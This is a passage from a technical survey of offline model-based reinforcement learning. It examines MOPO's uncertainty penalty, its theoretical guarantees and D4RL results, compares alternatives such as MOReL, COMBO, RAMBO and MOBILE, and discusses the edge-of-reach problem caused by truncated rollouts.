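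MOPO therefore allows unfamiliar actions, which BCQ forbids, whenever their predicted gain is greater than their penalty. A policy may pass through a few uncertain states to reach a better result. The theorem applies to every policy, including the behaviour policy. The model has been trained on that policy's data and should be fairly accurate for it, so MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. It can do much better if a good policy stays where the model is accurate.

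Yu and colleagues also describe the trade-off using a limit δ on the total error. The return of MOPO's policy is at least that of the best policy within the limit, minus 2λδ. A higher limit allows better policies but increases the deduction. The guarantee holds for every value of δ, so nobody has to choose one.

The guarantee can be very weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an estimated error of just 0.01 at every step, λ is 99 and ε_u is 1. The theorem then allows a loss of 198, although no return can exceed 100. Like MBPO's bounds, it is mainly useful for suggesting how to design the algorithm.

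*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied MOPO's penalty to a policy trained with PPO on ANYmal-D, a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty weight λ narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and in the simulator, but also lowered the reward in the model.

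### The practical algorithm

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes MOPO as one iteration of MBPO. MOPO fits the model once to the fixed dataset and keeps the five of its seven networks with the smallest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. It then alternates short branched rollouts with SAC updates, as MBPO does, but collects no more data. It subtracts λu(s, a) from every predicted reward before storing the transition.

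Real transitions make up 5% of each training batch, but they appear to matter little. Yu and colleagues trained an unpenalised version without real transitions on twelve datasets. It did better than the version with 5% real data on six datasets, and the difference was within one standard deviation on nine of the twelve.

For u, MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts:

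u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σⁱ(s, a)‖,

where Σⁱ holds the standard deviations that network i predicts for the reward and each component of the next state. The norm combines them into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Taking the largest of these numbers is meant to be cautious. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee.

A model's predicted standard deviation also differs from its error. If the next state in the example is coded as 1 for the goal and 0 for the pit, the wrong model, which uses a probability of 0.9, predicts a standard deviation of 0.30. A perfect model would predict 0.46, because a 70% chance is less certain than a 90% chance. It would therefore receive the larger penalty despite having zero error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have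 interpreted such penalties as reflecting aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

### The theoretical penalty and the tuned one

In the theory, λ = γr_max/(1 − γ). *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes MOPO among its algorithms, uses γ = 0.99, and at that value λ is 99 times the largest reward. If a robot could earn up to 3 per step, λ would be 297, and a total variation distance of 0.1 would subtract nearly 30 from the reward for a single step.

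Yu and colleagues used far smaller values of λ in their experiments: 1 on eight of the twelve D4RL datasets, 0.5 on halfcheetah-random, 2 on walker2d-medium-expert, and 5 on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium. The rollout length k was 1 or 5. These values of λ aren't directly comparable with the theoretical one, because they multiply a standard deviation, which has different units and no upper limit. But with these values, the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm used in the experiments.

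*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that is provably correct. A provable guarantee would require a penalty about as large as the highest possible value, V_max, for state-action pairs outside the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty like this in its analysis, proportional to estimated uncertainty inside a trusted region and equal to V_max outside it.

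Choosing λ by experiment also weakens the claim that MOPO is fully offline. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 for both k and λ and reported the combination that performed best in the real environment, averaged over three random seeds. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) find in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that this kind of tuning is common in offline research. They warn that reported scores are often not directly comparable because the amount of tuning varies between papers. They also note that earlier model-based methods copied the rule for ending an episode from the real environment, which a dataset may not provide.

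### Results on D4RL

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on the three D4RL robots with six random seeds. They also ran MBPO offline, with no penalty, and took the other methods' scores from the D4RL paper. BRAC-v is the version of BRAC that penalises departures from the behaviour policy in both the actor and the critic. The comparison doesn't include BCQ.

| Dataset | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
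|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 2.1 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| hopper-random | 1.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| walker2d-random | 9.8 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | 38.6 | 45.5 | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| hopper-medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| halfcheetah-mixed | 38.4 | 36.2 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
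| hopper-mixed | 11.8 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| walker2d-mixed | 11.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 35.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.4 | 26.0 | 66.6 | 7.6 | 44.6 |

MOPO has the highest score on six of the twelve datasets, including all three mixed ones. Its average score is 36.7, compared with 30.0 for BRAC-v, 26.3 for BEAR, 25.1 for cloning and 23.5 for MBPO. The mixed datasets suit MOPO because they come from many successive policies, so the model trains on a wider range of actions.

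MBPO did surprisingly well offline, given that it was designed for agents that collect new data. It outperformed SAC, which uses the same actor and critic but has no model, on every dataset except hopper-random. On hopper-mixed, MBPO scored 49.8 and SAC scored 1.9, so most of MOPO's score of 67.5 may come from the model rather than the penalty. The standard deviations across seeds were 24.7 for MOPO and 30.4 for MBPO, so the 17.7-point difference between them could be chance. But MOPO scored higher than MBPO on eleven of the twelve datasets, which is good evidence that the penalty helps overall.

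MOPO's results were weakest relative to the other methods on the medium datasets. On walker2d-medium it scored 17.8, with a standard deviation of 19.3, while BRAC-v scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of actions in these datasets makes it hard to learn a model that generalises. In that case, staying close to the behaviour policy is the better strategy, and they suggest combining the penalty with the policy constraints of BEAR or BRAC.

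The MOPO paper also describes MOPO as the strongest method on most of the medium-expert datasets, but the table doesn't support this. MOPO leads only on HalfCheetah, where its standard deviation is 38.0. On hopper-medium-expert it scored 23.7, less than half of MBPO's 56.0 and far below behavior cloning's 111.9. MOPO and MBPO both used five-step rollouts there, so the penalty may have made the result worse.

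This failure is hard to reconcile with Theorem 4.4. A cloned policy stays near the logged data, where the model should be accurate, so its total error should be small and MOPO should do almost as well. Either the estimated error was large even for the cloned policy, or training failed to find the policy with the best penalised return. The theorem assumes that the agent finds that policy, which SAC doesn't guarantee.

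These results date from 2020 and are not a current ranking. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025), for example, retrained MOPO on the newer "v2" datasets before comparing it with other methods. Scores from the original table shouldn't be mixed with v2 scores.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

On D4RL, an agent can often do well by selecting and recombining logged behaviour. Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which the reward differs from the one the data-collecting policy was trained to maximise. For each task, they trained SAC for a million steps to make a robot run forward, kept the whole replay buffer, and recalculated its rewards for a new goal.

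In halfcheetah-jump, the robot earns extra reward equal to 15 times its rise above the starting position. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot has to run at 30 degrees to its original direction. The table gives unnormalised average returns.

| Source of the return | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged episode | −1,022.6 | 866.7 |
| Best logged episode | 1,808.6 | 2,311.9 |
| SAC | −3,588.2 | −966.4 |
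| BEAR | 16.8 | 1,658.2 |
| BRAC-v | 871.0 | 2,333.0 |
| MBPO | 2,971.4 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | 4,016.6 | 2,530.9 |

The jumping result is strong evidence that a model can help an agent outperform the episodes in its data. MOPO's return was more than twice that of the best logged episode, which none of the model-free methods matched. MBPO also beat that episode, but its returns had a standard deviation of 1,262, compared with 144 for MOPO.

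The evidence from ant-angle is weaker. MOPO beat the best logged episode by about 9%, and BRAC-v roughly matched that episode. A policy that copies forward running earns much of the reward at 30 degrees, because its speed in that direction is about 87% of its forward speed. MBPO failed almost completely, so a model without a penalty was not enough.

For these two tasks, Yu and colleagues used random actions in the imagined rollouts instead of the current policy's actions, because this gave better results. They suggest that random actions explore more unfamiliar states. SAC can learn from these rollouts because it is off-policy, but the results test a somewhat different algorithm from the D4RL results. The rollouts were also longer on ant-angle, at 25 steps.

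### What the penalty and the ensemble contribute

To find out which parts of MOPO matter, Yu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. These are average returns again:

| Version | halfcheetah-mixed | walker2d-mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6,405.8 | 1,916.4 | 4,016.6 | 2,530.9 |
| MOPO, penalty from ensemble disagreement | 6,448.7 | 1,923.6 | 3,577.3 | 2,256.0 |
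| MOPO, no penalty | 6,409.1 | 1,421.2 | −980.8 | 18.6 |
| MBPO | 5,598.4 | 1,021.8 | 2,971.4 | 13.6 |
| MBPO, single network | 2,247.2 | 500.3 | −68.7 | −720.1 |
| MOPO, penalty from true model error | 6,984.0 | not tested | 3,818.6 | not tested |

On halfcheetah-mixed, removing the penalty did not change the average return but raised its standard deviation from 35 to 429. On the two tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data, removing the penalty reduced the average return to near zero or below. This fits the theory, since a penalty for model error should matter most where the policy has to rely on the model far from the data.

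The size of the penalty's effect on halfcheetah-jump is uncertain, however. On average, MOPO scored about 5,000 points more than its version without a penalty, but only about 1,000 more than MBPO, which also has no penalty. The unpenalised MOPO's results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5,625.

Even without a penalty, replacing the ensemble with a single network cut MBPO's return on halfcheetah-mixed by more than half. But an ensemble may not be necessary, since Benechehab and colleagues later got better D4RL results from a single autoregressive model, which predicts the components of the next state one after another. MOPO's normal distribution treats these components as independent, which ignores the physical relationships between them.

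Yu and colleagues also tested penalties based on the model's true error, which they calculated from the simulator. This raised the return on halfcheetah-mixed by about 9% but lowered it slightly on halfcheetah-jump. They take the small differences as a sign that the predicted standard deviation estimates error well. The results are reasonable evidence of this for these two tasks, but the theorem requires an upper bound on the error, and an estimate can lead to a good policy without being one. Replacing the largest standard deviation in the ensemble with the average made little difference on halfcheetah-jump.

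### How far MOPO can leave the data

To find the limits of this generalisation, Yu and colleagues turned the target direction for the ant further away from the logged one.

| Target angle | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 1,105.5 | 3,168.7 | 2,571.3 |
| 60 degrees | 846.7 | 1,953.7 | 840.5 |
| 90 degrees | −901.6 | 838.8 | −503.2 |

At 45 degrees, MOPO still did much better than the average logged episode but no longer beat the best one. At 60 degrees it only matched the average, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise to a task whose states lie completely outside the data. A penalty can discourage the agent from relying on the model in those states, but it can't supply the missing information about how the robot moves sideways.

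The MOPO paper also reports results from a medical simulation in which the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs. The data came from the first 200,000 steps of an online SAC agent's training. MOPO's return was 13,484.6, higher than BEAR's 11,709.1 but lower than the best logged episode's 15,986.2. The lead over BEAR is uncertain because MOPO was run with only three seeds and its standard deviation was 3,900.7. The online agent reached 25,716.3, nearly twice MOPO's return.

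## How well do uncertainty estimates track the model's real errors?

MOPO's lower bound holds only if the error estimate is never too low, which no practical estimator can guarantee. For good results, it may be enough that the estimate is high where the model's error is high and low elsewhere, since a suitable penalty weight λ can then steer the policy away from bad predictions. But if a badly wrong prediction has a low estimate, raising λ won't help, because doing so penalises other actions more than the bad one.

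### When every network makes the same mistake

Many penalties rely on disagreement within an ensemble. Let μᵢ be network i's prediction of some quantity, μ̄ the average prediction and y the true value. Then

mean (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + mean (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which the agent can compute. The middle term is the error they share, which the agent can't compute without knowing y. If five networks predict that a leaning robot will move at 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 metres per second, but it falls and stops, the disagreement is 0.004 and the shared error is 9.

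The five networks are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture and nearly the same data, so they may all extend the same trend beyond the point where it holds. MBPO's failure on the humanoid task was probably an example.

### Randomness and missing data

MOPO's penalty uses the standard deviation that each network predicts. Each network learns to predict it from the gaps between its predictions and the logged outcomes. If the environment is random, the standard deviation stays large however much data there is. Training doesn't determine its value where there are no data.

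Suppose an ensemble has four networks. One action leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the dataset contains it thousands of times, so every network correctly predicts a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another action always leads to the same state but is missing from the data. For this action, two networks predict 0 and two predict 1, all with a standard deviation near 0.

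| Measure | Random outcome, well predicted | Fixed outcome, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the two actions, MOPO's measure penalises only the one whose outcomes the model predicts well. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble penalises both equally, because it combines the predicted variances with the disagreement between the models' predictions.

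This problem hardly shows on the D4RL robots because they move deterministically. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all prediction error is then epistemic, meaning it comes from too little data or from a model of the wrong form. A large predicted standard deviation is therefore a sign that the network fits poorly at that point. Success on these robots is weak evidence that the predicted standard deviation would work as an error measure where outcomes are random, as in medicine.

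### Six measures against the true error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six uncertainty measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Three are in the table above. The other three are the variance of the whole ensemble, the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks give to a sampled next state, and the KL divergence between one network's prediction and the combined prediction of the rest.

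In the first test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on the robot's other datasets. In the second test, they examined model exploitation directly. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator and compared the true next state with the prediction. They measured the error as a squared distance rather than as total variation.

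The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the true error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about their order.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
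| Largest disagreement | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first four measures are clearly informative, and choosing among them matters less than avoiding the last two. But on HalfCheetah all four did worse on the exploiting policies, which is where a penalty is needed. The test may even overstate how well they work, because those policies were trained without a penalty. Training with one pushes a policy toward states where the model is too optimistic and the penalty is small.

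A high rank correlation also doesn't make an estimator admissible in MOPO's sense. Halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged but could push many estimates below the true error.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), however, found in *COMBO* that MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the model's error poorly on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data. This need not ruin the policy, since MOPO did about as well on halfcheetah-jump with a penalty based on this measure as with one based on the true error.

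Lu and colleagues also found that the error in a single rollout tends to come in spikes, after which predictions can become accurate again, rather than simply growing. So they tested whether each uncertainty measure could pick out the largest errors. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a step with one of the worst 10% of errors than for a step outside that group 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, this rose to 93%, but such errors are so rare that about three-quarters of the steps flagged were false alarms, averaged over flagging thresholds.

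The same measure detected distance from the data less well, at 79% compared with 90%. Some imagined states were far from any logged state but had accurate predictions, and others were close to logged states but had inaccurate ones. An uncertainty penalty therefore lets the policy use accurate predictions far from the data, which Lu and colleagues suggest may partly explain why model-based methods succeed.

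### Larger penalties and longer rollouts

The number of networks affects the size of the penalty as well as its accuracy. A penalty that takes the maximum over the networks cannot fall as more are added, so a λ chosen for five networks may be too large for fifteen. The ensemble standard deviation changes much less. Lu and colleagues found that the best number of networks depended on the robot, the data and the measure.

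They then searched over the measure, λ, the rollout length k and the number of networks together, separately for each of the twelve D4RL datasets. The average score was 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings in the same code. The improvement was statistically significant on nine datasets. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | λ found | k found | Original settings | Tuned settings |
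|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 4.56 | 5 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
| hopper-medium | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| walker2d-mixed | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |

The search often chose rollouts far longer than MOPO's one or five steps. This suggests that a large enough penalty can keep the extra model errors from doing harm.

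On hopper-medium-expert, where MOPO scored poorly, the search kept MOPO's own uncertainty measure but raised λ from 1 to 39, k from 5 to 43 and the number of networks from seven to twelve. The original penalty was probably too weak for this dataset, which helps explain the poor score. Because all three settings changed at once, it is unclear which change mattered most.

On two robot-hand tasks, one using a pen and the other a hammer, the tuned method improved on MOPO but mostly scored far below CQL. With expert data on the pen task, it scored 50.6 and CQL scored 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model failed to capture the rare rewards in these tasks, which a better penalty would not fix.

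### One calibrated network instead of an ensemble

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often things happen. For example, half of the true values should fall below its predicted median. Benechehab and colleagues measured models' calibration error on held-out Hopper data, with 0 meaning perfect calibration. On the medium dataset, the ensemble scored 0.233, a single ordinary network 0.117 and a single autoregressive network 0.056.

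The ensemble overestimated its own error. The suggested explanation is that each network already predicted a reasonable spread, and combining the networks added their disagreement to it. In the policy tests, the autoregressive model scored 67.0 on the medium dataset and 70.6 on the mixed one, while the ensemble scored 14.1 and 29.0. Their scores on the random dataset were almost equal.

These tests cover only Hopper, with three random seeds, and Benechehab and colleagues kept the policy with the best real return from each run. The calibration test used held-out data from the same dataset, so it can't show whether a model's uncertainty estimates track its errors in regions that only the new policy visits. The autoregressive model was often worse over longer rollouts. On the random dataset, it explained 50% of the variation ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble. It may have produced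 good policies anyway because SAC learns from one transition at a time.

### MOReL: stopping at uncertain actions

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is known only if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most α. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, HALT, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from HALT is −100.

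If κ equals the largest possible reward r_max, and the model has the right starting states, a policy's return in this pessimistic process exceeds its real return by at most

2γr_max α/(1 − γ)².

With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this is 198, almost the full width of the range of possible returns, −100 to 100. The return can also be too low, by the same amount plus 2r_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. At γ = 0.99, the added term falls from about 181 when T is 10 to about 10 when T is 300.

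MOReL's guarantee thus needs a reliable test of which state-action pairs are known. Such a test is as hard to obtain as MOPO's admissible estimator. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues call a pair unknown when the largest disagreement among four networks exceeds a threshold. If the networks all make the same error, they agree, so the pair counts as known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward function and uses a known set that is easier to construct.

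MOReL averaged 64.4 on the twelve D4RL datasets, well above MOPO's 36.7, although MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets. In a separate test on data from partly trained policies, a version of MOReL without the pessimism often did as well as BCQ and BEAR at first. On three of the four robots, its performance fell after a few hundred training steps while MOReL's stayed stable, which is good evidence that the pessimism helps.

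It is much less clear that stopping a rollout is better than lowering its rewards. MOReL uses a different policy-training algorithm from MOPO, and its D4RL results come from the newer v2 datasets, in which the Hopper trajectories have higher returns. Lu and colleagues also found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state. They suggest penalising the bad step and continuing, since rollouts can recover from a spike in error.

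*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that also ends rollouts at uncertain state-action pairs. The paper shows that this is equivalent to planning in a process like MOReL's, but with a reward of 0 after the rollout ends instead of a large negative reward. Ending a rollout therefore discourages the policy from reaching such pairs only if continuing would have earned positive rewards.

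### COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE

COMBO applies CQL's idea to model-generated data and does without an uncertainty estimate. Its critic minimises

β(E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

Here ρ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the model, and D is the dataset. The second part is the ordinary Bellman error on a mixture of real and imagined data. With a table of values, each update lowers the target by

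β[ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / d_f(s, a),

where d is the frequency of the pair in the dataset and d_f its frequency in the mixture. If half the mixture is real and the imagined half follows ρ, every pair that the dataset lacks loses 2β. This is true even if the model predicts its outcome perfectly, so COMBO avoids the problem of estimating error by ignoring differences in error.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, COMBO's average value estimate for the starting states is a lower bound on the true average. The proof doesn't require an admissible error estimator, but how large β must be depends on the sampling error and the model's bias, which are unknown. On D4RL, COMBO averaged 66.8 and scored highest on eight of the twelve datasets, with cloning included in the comparison. On halfcheetah-jump, it scored 5,308.7, compared with MOPO's 4,016.6.

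RAMBO, introduced in 2022, trains the model against the policy. It looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over T̂ in 𝓜, of η_T̂(π),

where 𝓜 is a set of models that fit the logged data well and η_T̂(π) is the policy's return in model T̂. During training, the model learns to lower the policy's return while still fitting the data. Where the data leave an outcome open, it therefore predicts a bad one. The worst return is a lower bound if 𝓜 contains the true dynamics. This replaces the need for an error estimate at every pair with the need to choose a large enough set.

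MOBILE, from 2023, keeps an ensemble but measures disagreement about value. For each network i, let Yᵢ be the Bellman target averaged over the next states that the network predicts. MOBILE trains the critic towards

r + γQ(s', a') − β · sdᵢ(Yᵢ),

where sdᵢ is the standard deviation across the networks. If the networks predict different next states that are equally valuable, there is no penalty. A penalty based on total variation would still apply. But the values themselves are estimates, and the networks can still share an error. For the penalised target to be a lower bound, the deduction has to be at least as large as the model's error in that target.

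### A penalty for a walking robot

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied MOPO's approach to more complex robots. In their model, RWM-O, a recurrent network processes the last 32 observations, and five output networks each predict the next one. The penalty is λ times the variance of the five predicted means, so it leaves out the randomness each network predicts. They trained the policy with PPO and called the combination MOPO-PPO.

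On the four-legged ANYmal D, disagreement rose along with prediction error as the model ran on its own output, while the predicted randomness stayed low. That is encouraging, but both disagreement and error would tend to rise over a rollout anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how well disagreement separates good predictions from bad ones at the same step. The five outputs also share the recurrent network, so an error in that network could affect them all.

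Li and colleagues then varied λ and tested the policies outside the learned model. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided or failed to walk. At 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 worked well. They report that MOPO-PPO did better than the unpenalised methods in simulated tests with a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, especially at walking.

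Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) from the physical ANYmal D, collected by an expert that never fell, and ran it on the robot. They present a video rather than measured returns, which shows that the approach can work on hardware but not how reliably. In the appendix, they say the penalty alone is not enough for fully stable learning from these data, partly because the data lack contact labels. They suggest adding simulator data, which would bring back the dependence on a simulator that the method was meant to remove.

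### Choosing λ without the environment

An offline agent can't choose the penalty weight λ by running several policies in the real environment and keeping the best. It can't use the penalised return in the model either, because a larger λ lowers that return for any policy, so the highest achievable value always favours λ = 0. Choosing a weak penalty is risky: on ANYmal D, the policies with the weakest penalties did well in the model but failed outside it. Prediction error on held-out data also isn't enough to choose λ, because those data come from the behaviour policy.

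As a partial solution, Lu and colleagues adjusted λ during training until the average penalty λu over a sample of transitions was close to 1. This removes the effect of the measure's scale, so the same setting can be used for several datasets. With the ensemble standard deviation, ten networks and 20-step rollouts throughout, the average D4RL score was 49.0.

This suggests that nearly half of the gain from 34.2 to 65.2 does not require a separate search for each dataset. But the rule still needs a target for the average penalty, and a target of 1 may not suit a new problem. Choosing the better of two settings for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but an offline agent could not make that choice without a reliable way to compare the resulting policies.

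COMBO selects its settings without running policies in the environment. It takes the candidate with the lowest E_ρ[Q] − E_D[Q] from a small set, on the grounds that a low value means the critic isn't overestimating Q on model-generated data. A larger β also tends to lower this quantity, so the rule may favour more pessimism than necessary.

Researchers can't test a range of uncertainty penalties on patients. Shiranthika (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, combined MOPO with CQL and trained on clinical data from people with colon cancer. The thesis compares the recommended doses with those the patients received. Agreement would show that the policy resembles clinical practice, but where the doses differ, the comparison can't show whether the policy found a better treatment or exploited a model error.

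## Does cutting rollouts short create errors of its own?

MOPO and MOBILE subtract penalties because a learned model makes mistakes, but those mistakes are not the only problem. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, and performance collapsed on most of the datasets they tried. If model errors were the only problem, an agent with a perfect model would need no penalty, and a better model would never make the agent worse.

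### A perfect model and a worse agent

Everything else stayed the same, including the SAC agent and the short rollouts from logged states. The D4RL robots move deterministically, so a perfect model has no spread to predict, and several perfect models cannot disagree. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero, which leaves MBPO running offline with flawless predictions. Sims and colleagues compared this version with MOBILE using a learned model:

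| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same procedure, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| hopper-mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| walker2d-mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

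The average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Training failed on every Walker2d dataset and on two of the three Hopper datasets, while HalfCheetah scores fell much less. The first two scores under the true dynamics are identical, as are their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error. In a related test on walker2d-medium-expert, Sims and colleagues gradually shifted the model's predictions from the learned ones towards the true ones. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200.

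The test is artificial, since nobody with a perfect simulator would stop rollouts after a few steps. It is still informative because SAC learns these tasks well when it trains on whole episodes in the same simulator, and the test changes only where the trajectories start and how soon they end.

The test doesn't cover every offline method that uses a model. COMBO would still lower the values of imagined state-action pairs even if the model predicted them correctly. Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that fail, but MOReL can run its model for up to 500 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The result for short rollouts may therefore not apply to MOReL.

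### States that only the last step can reach

Sims and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with what they call edge-of-reach states. These are states that some policy can reach on the last step of a k-step rollout, but that no policy can reach sooner.

In a row of numbered states, an agent can stay or move one place left or right. The dataset contains states 0, 1 and 2, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout from state 2 can reach state 3 on its first step and state 4 on its second. No rollout can reach state 4 earlier, so it is edge-of-reach.

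Each imagined step enters the training data as a transition (s, a, r, s'). State 3 appears as s' when a rollout reaches it and as s when a rollout continues from it, so the critic trains on state 3. State 4 appears only as s'. The Bellman target for moving right from state 3 is r + γQ(4, π(4)), but no transition starts in state 4, so nothing corrects the critic's value for it. More rollouts would not help, because every rollout that reaches state 4 ends there.

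Suppose that γ = 0.9, staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, and all other rewards are 0. The best policy from state 1 is to stay there, which is worth 10. If the critic's value for state 4 happens to be 20, moving right is worth 18 in state 3, 16.2 in state 2 and 14.6 in state 1. Staying in state 1 for one more step before moving right is worth only 14.1. The policy therefore leaves the only state that gives a reward and moves towards one whose value the critic never learned, even though all the model's predictions were correct. Sims and colleagues prove more generally that an error of ε at an edge-of-reach state adds an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the value at step t of the rollout.

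In a table, the value of state 4 would at least stay at 20, but in a neural network, raising the value of state 3 usually changes the value of state 4 too. If the network's output for state 4 is always 20% higher than for state 3, every round of updates multiplies both values by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so after 100 rounds they are about 2,200 times as large.

The error from cutting rollouts short is closely related to the extrapolation error that BCQ was designed to prevent. In BCQ's setting, the data include the next state but may not include the action that the target uses there. With truncated rollouts, the current policy or a recent version of it chooses the actions in both the rollouts and the targets, so the actions match but some states are missing. Some next states are neither terminal nor the start of another transition, so the data are not coherent in the terms of BCQ's theory.

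MBPO can escape this problem online. A policy that heads for state 4 eventually gets there in the real environment, which adds state 4 to the replay buffer. Later rollouts can then start from it, and the critic learns its value. An offline agent has a fixed set of starting states, so its rollouts never reach state 4 throughout training.

The definition is less clear-cut when states are continuous. With k = 1, almost every imagined next state is strictly edge-of-reach, since hardly any will match a logged state exactly. The harm this does depends on whether the critic has trained on similar states, and so on the data's coverage. For models with random outcomes, Sims and colleagues relax the definition to include states that earlier steps reach with only a very small probability.

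### Values too large for the rewards

With a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values on walker2d-medium-expert grew past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a value can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, so an honest value of that size would need rewards of about 10⁸ at every step. The rewards that the agent actually received in the model stayed below 10, and they were no higher than the true ones:

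| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper-mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This is strong evidence that inflated reward predictions did not cause the explosion, but errors in the model's next-state predictions could still have contributed. The model might predict ordinary rewards on the way to a state that the real robot could never reach, where the critic's value is untrained. Model error and truncation would then cause the failure together.

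Sims and colleagues built a simple environment to study truncation alone. The agent moves a point around a plane, and the next state is the current position plus the action. The agent trains on the true dynamics. Rollouts start inside a square and last ten steps, while a full episode lasts thirty.

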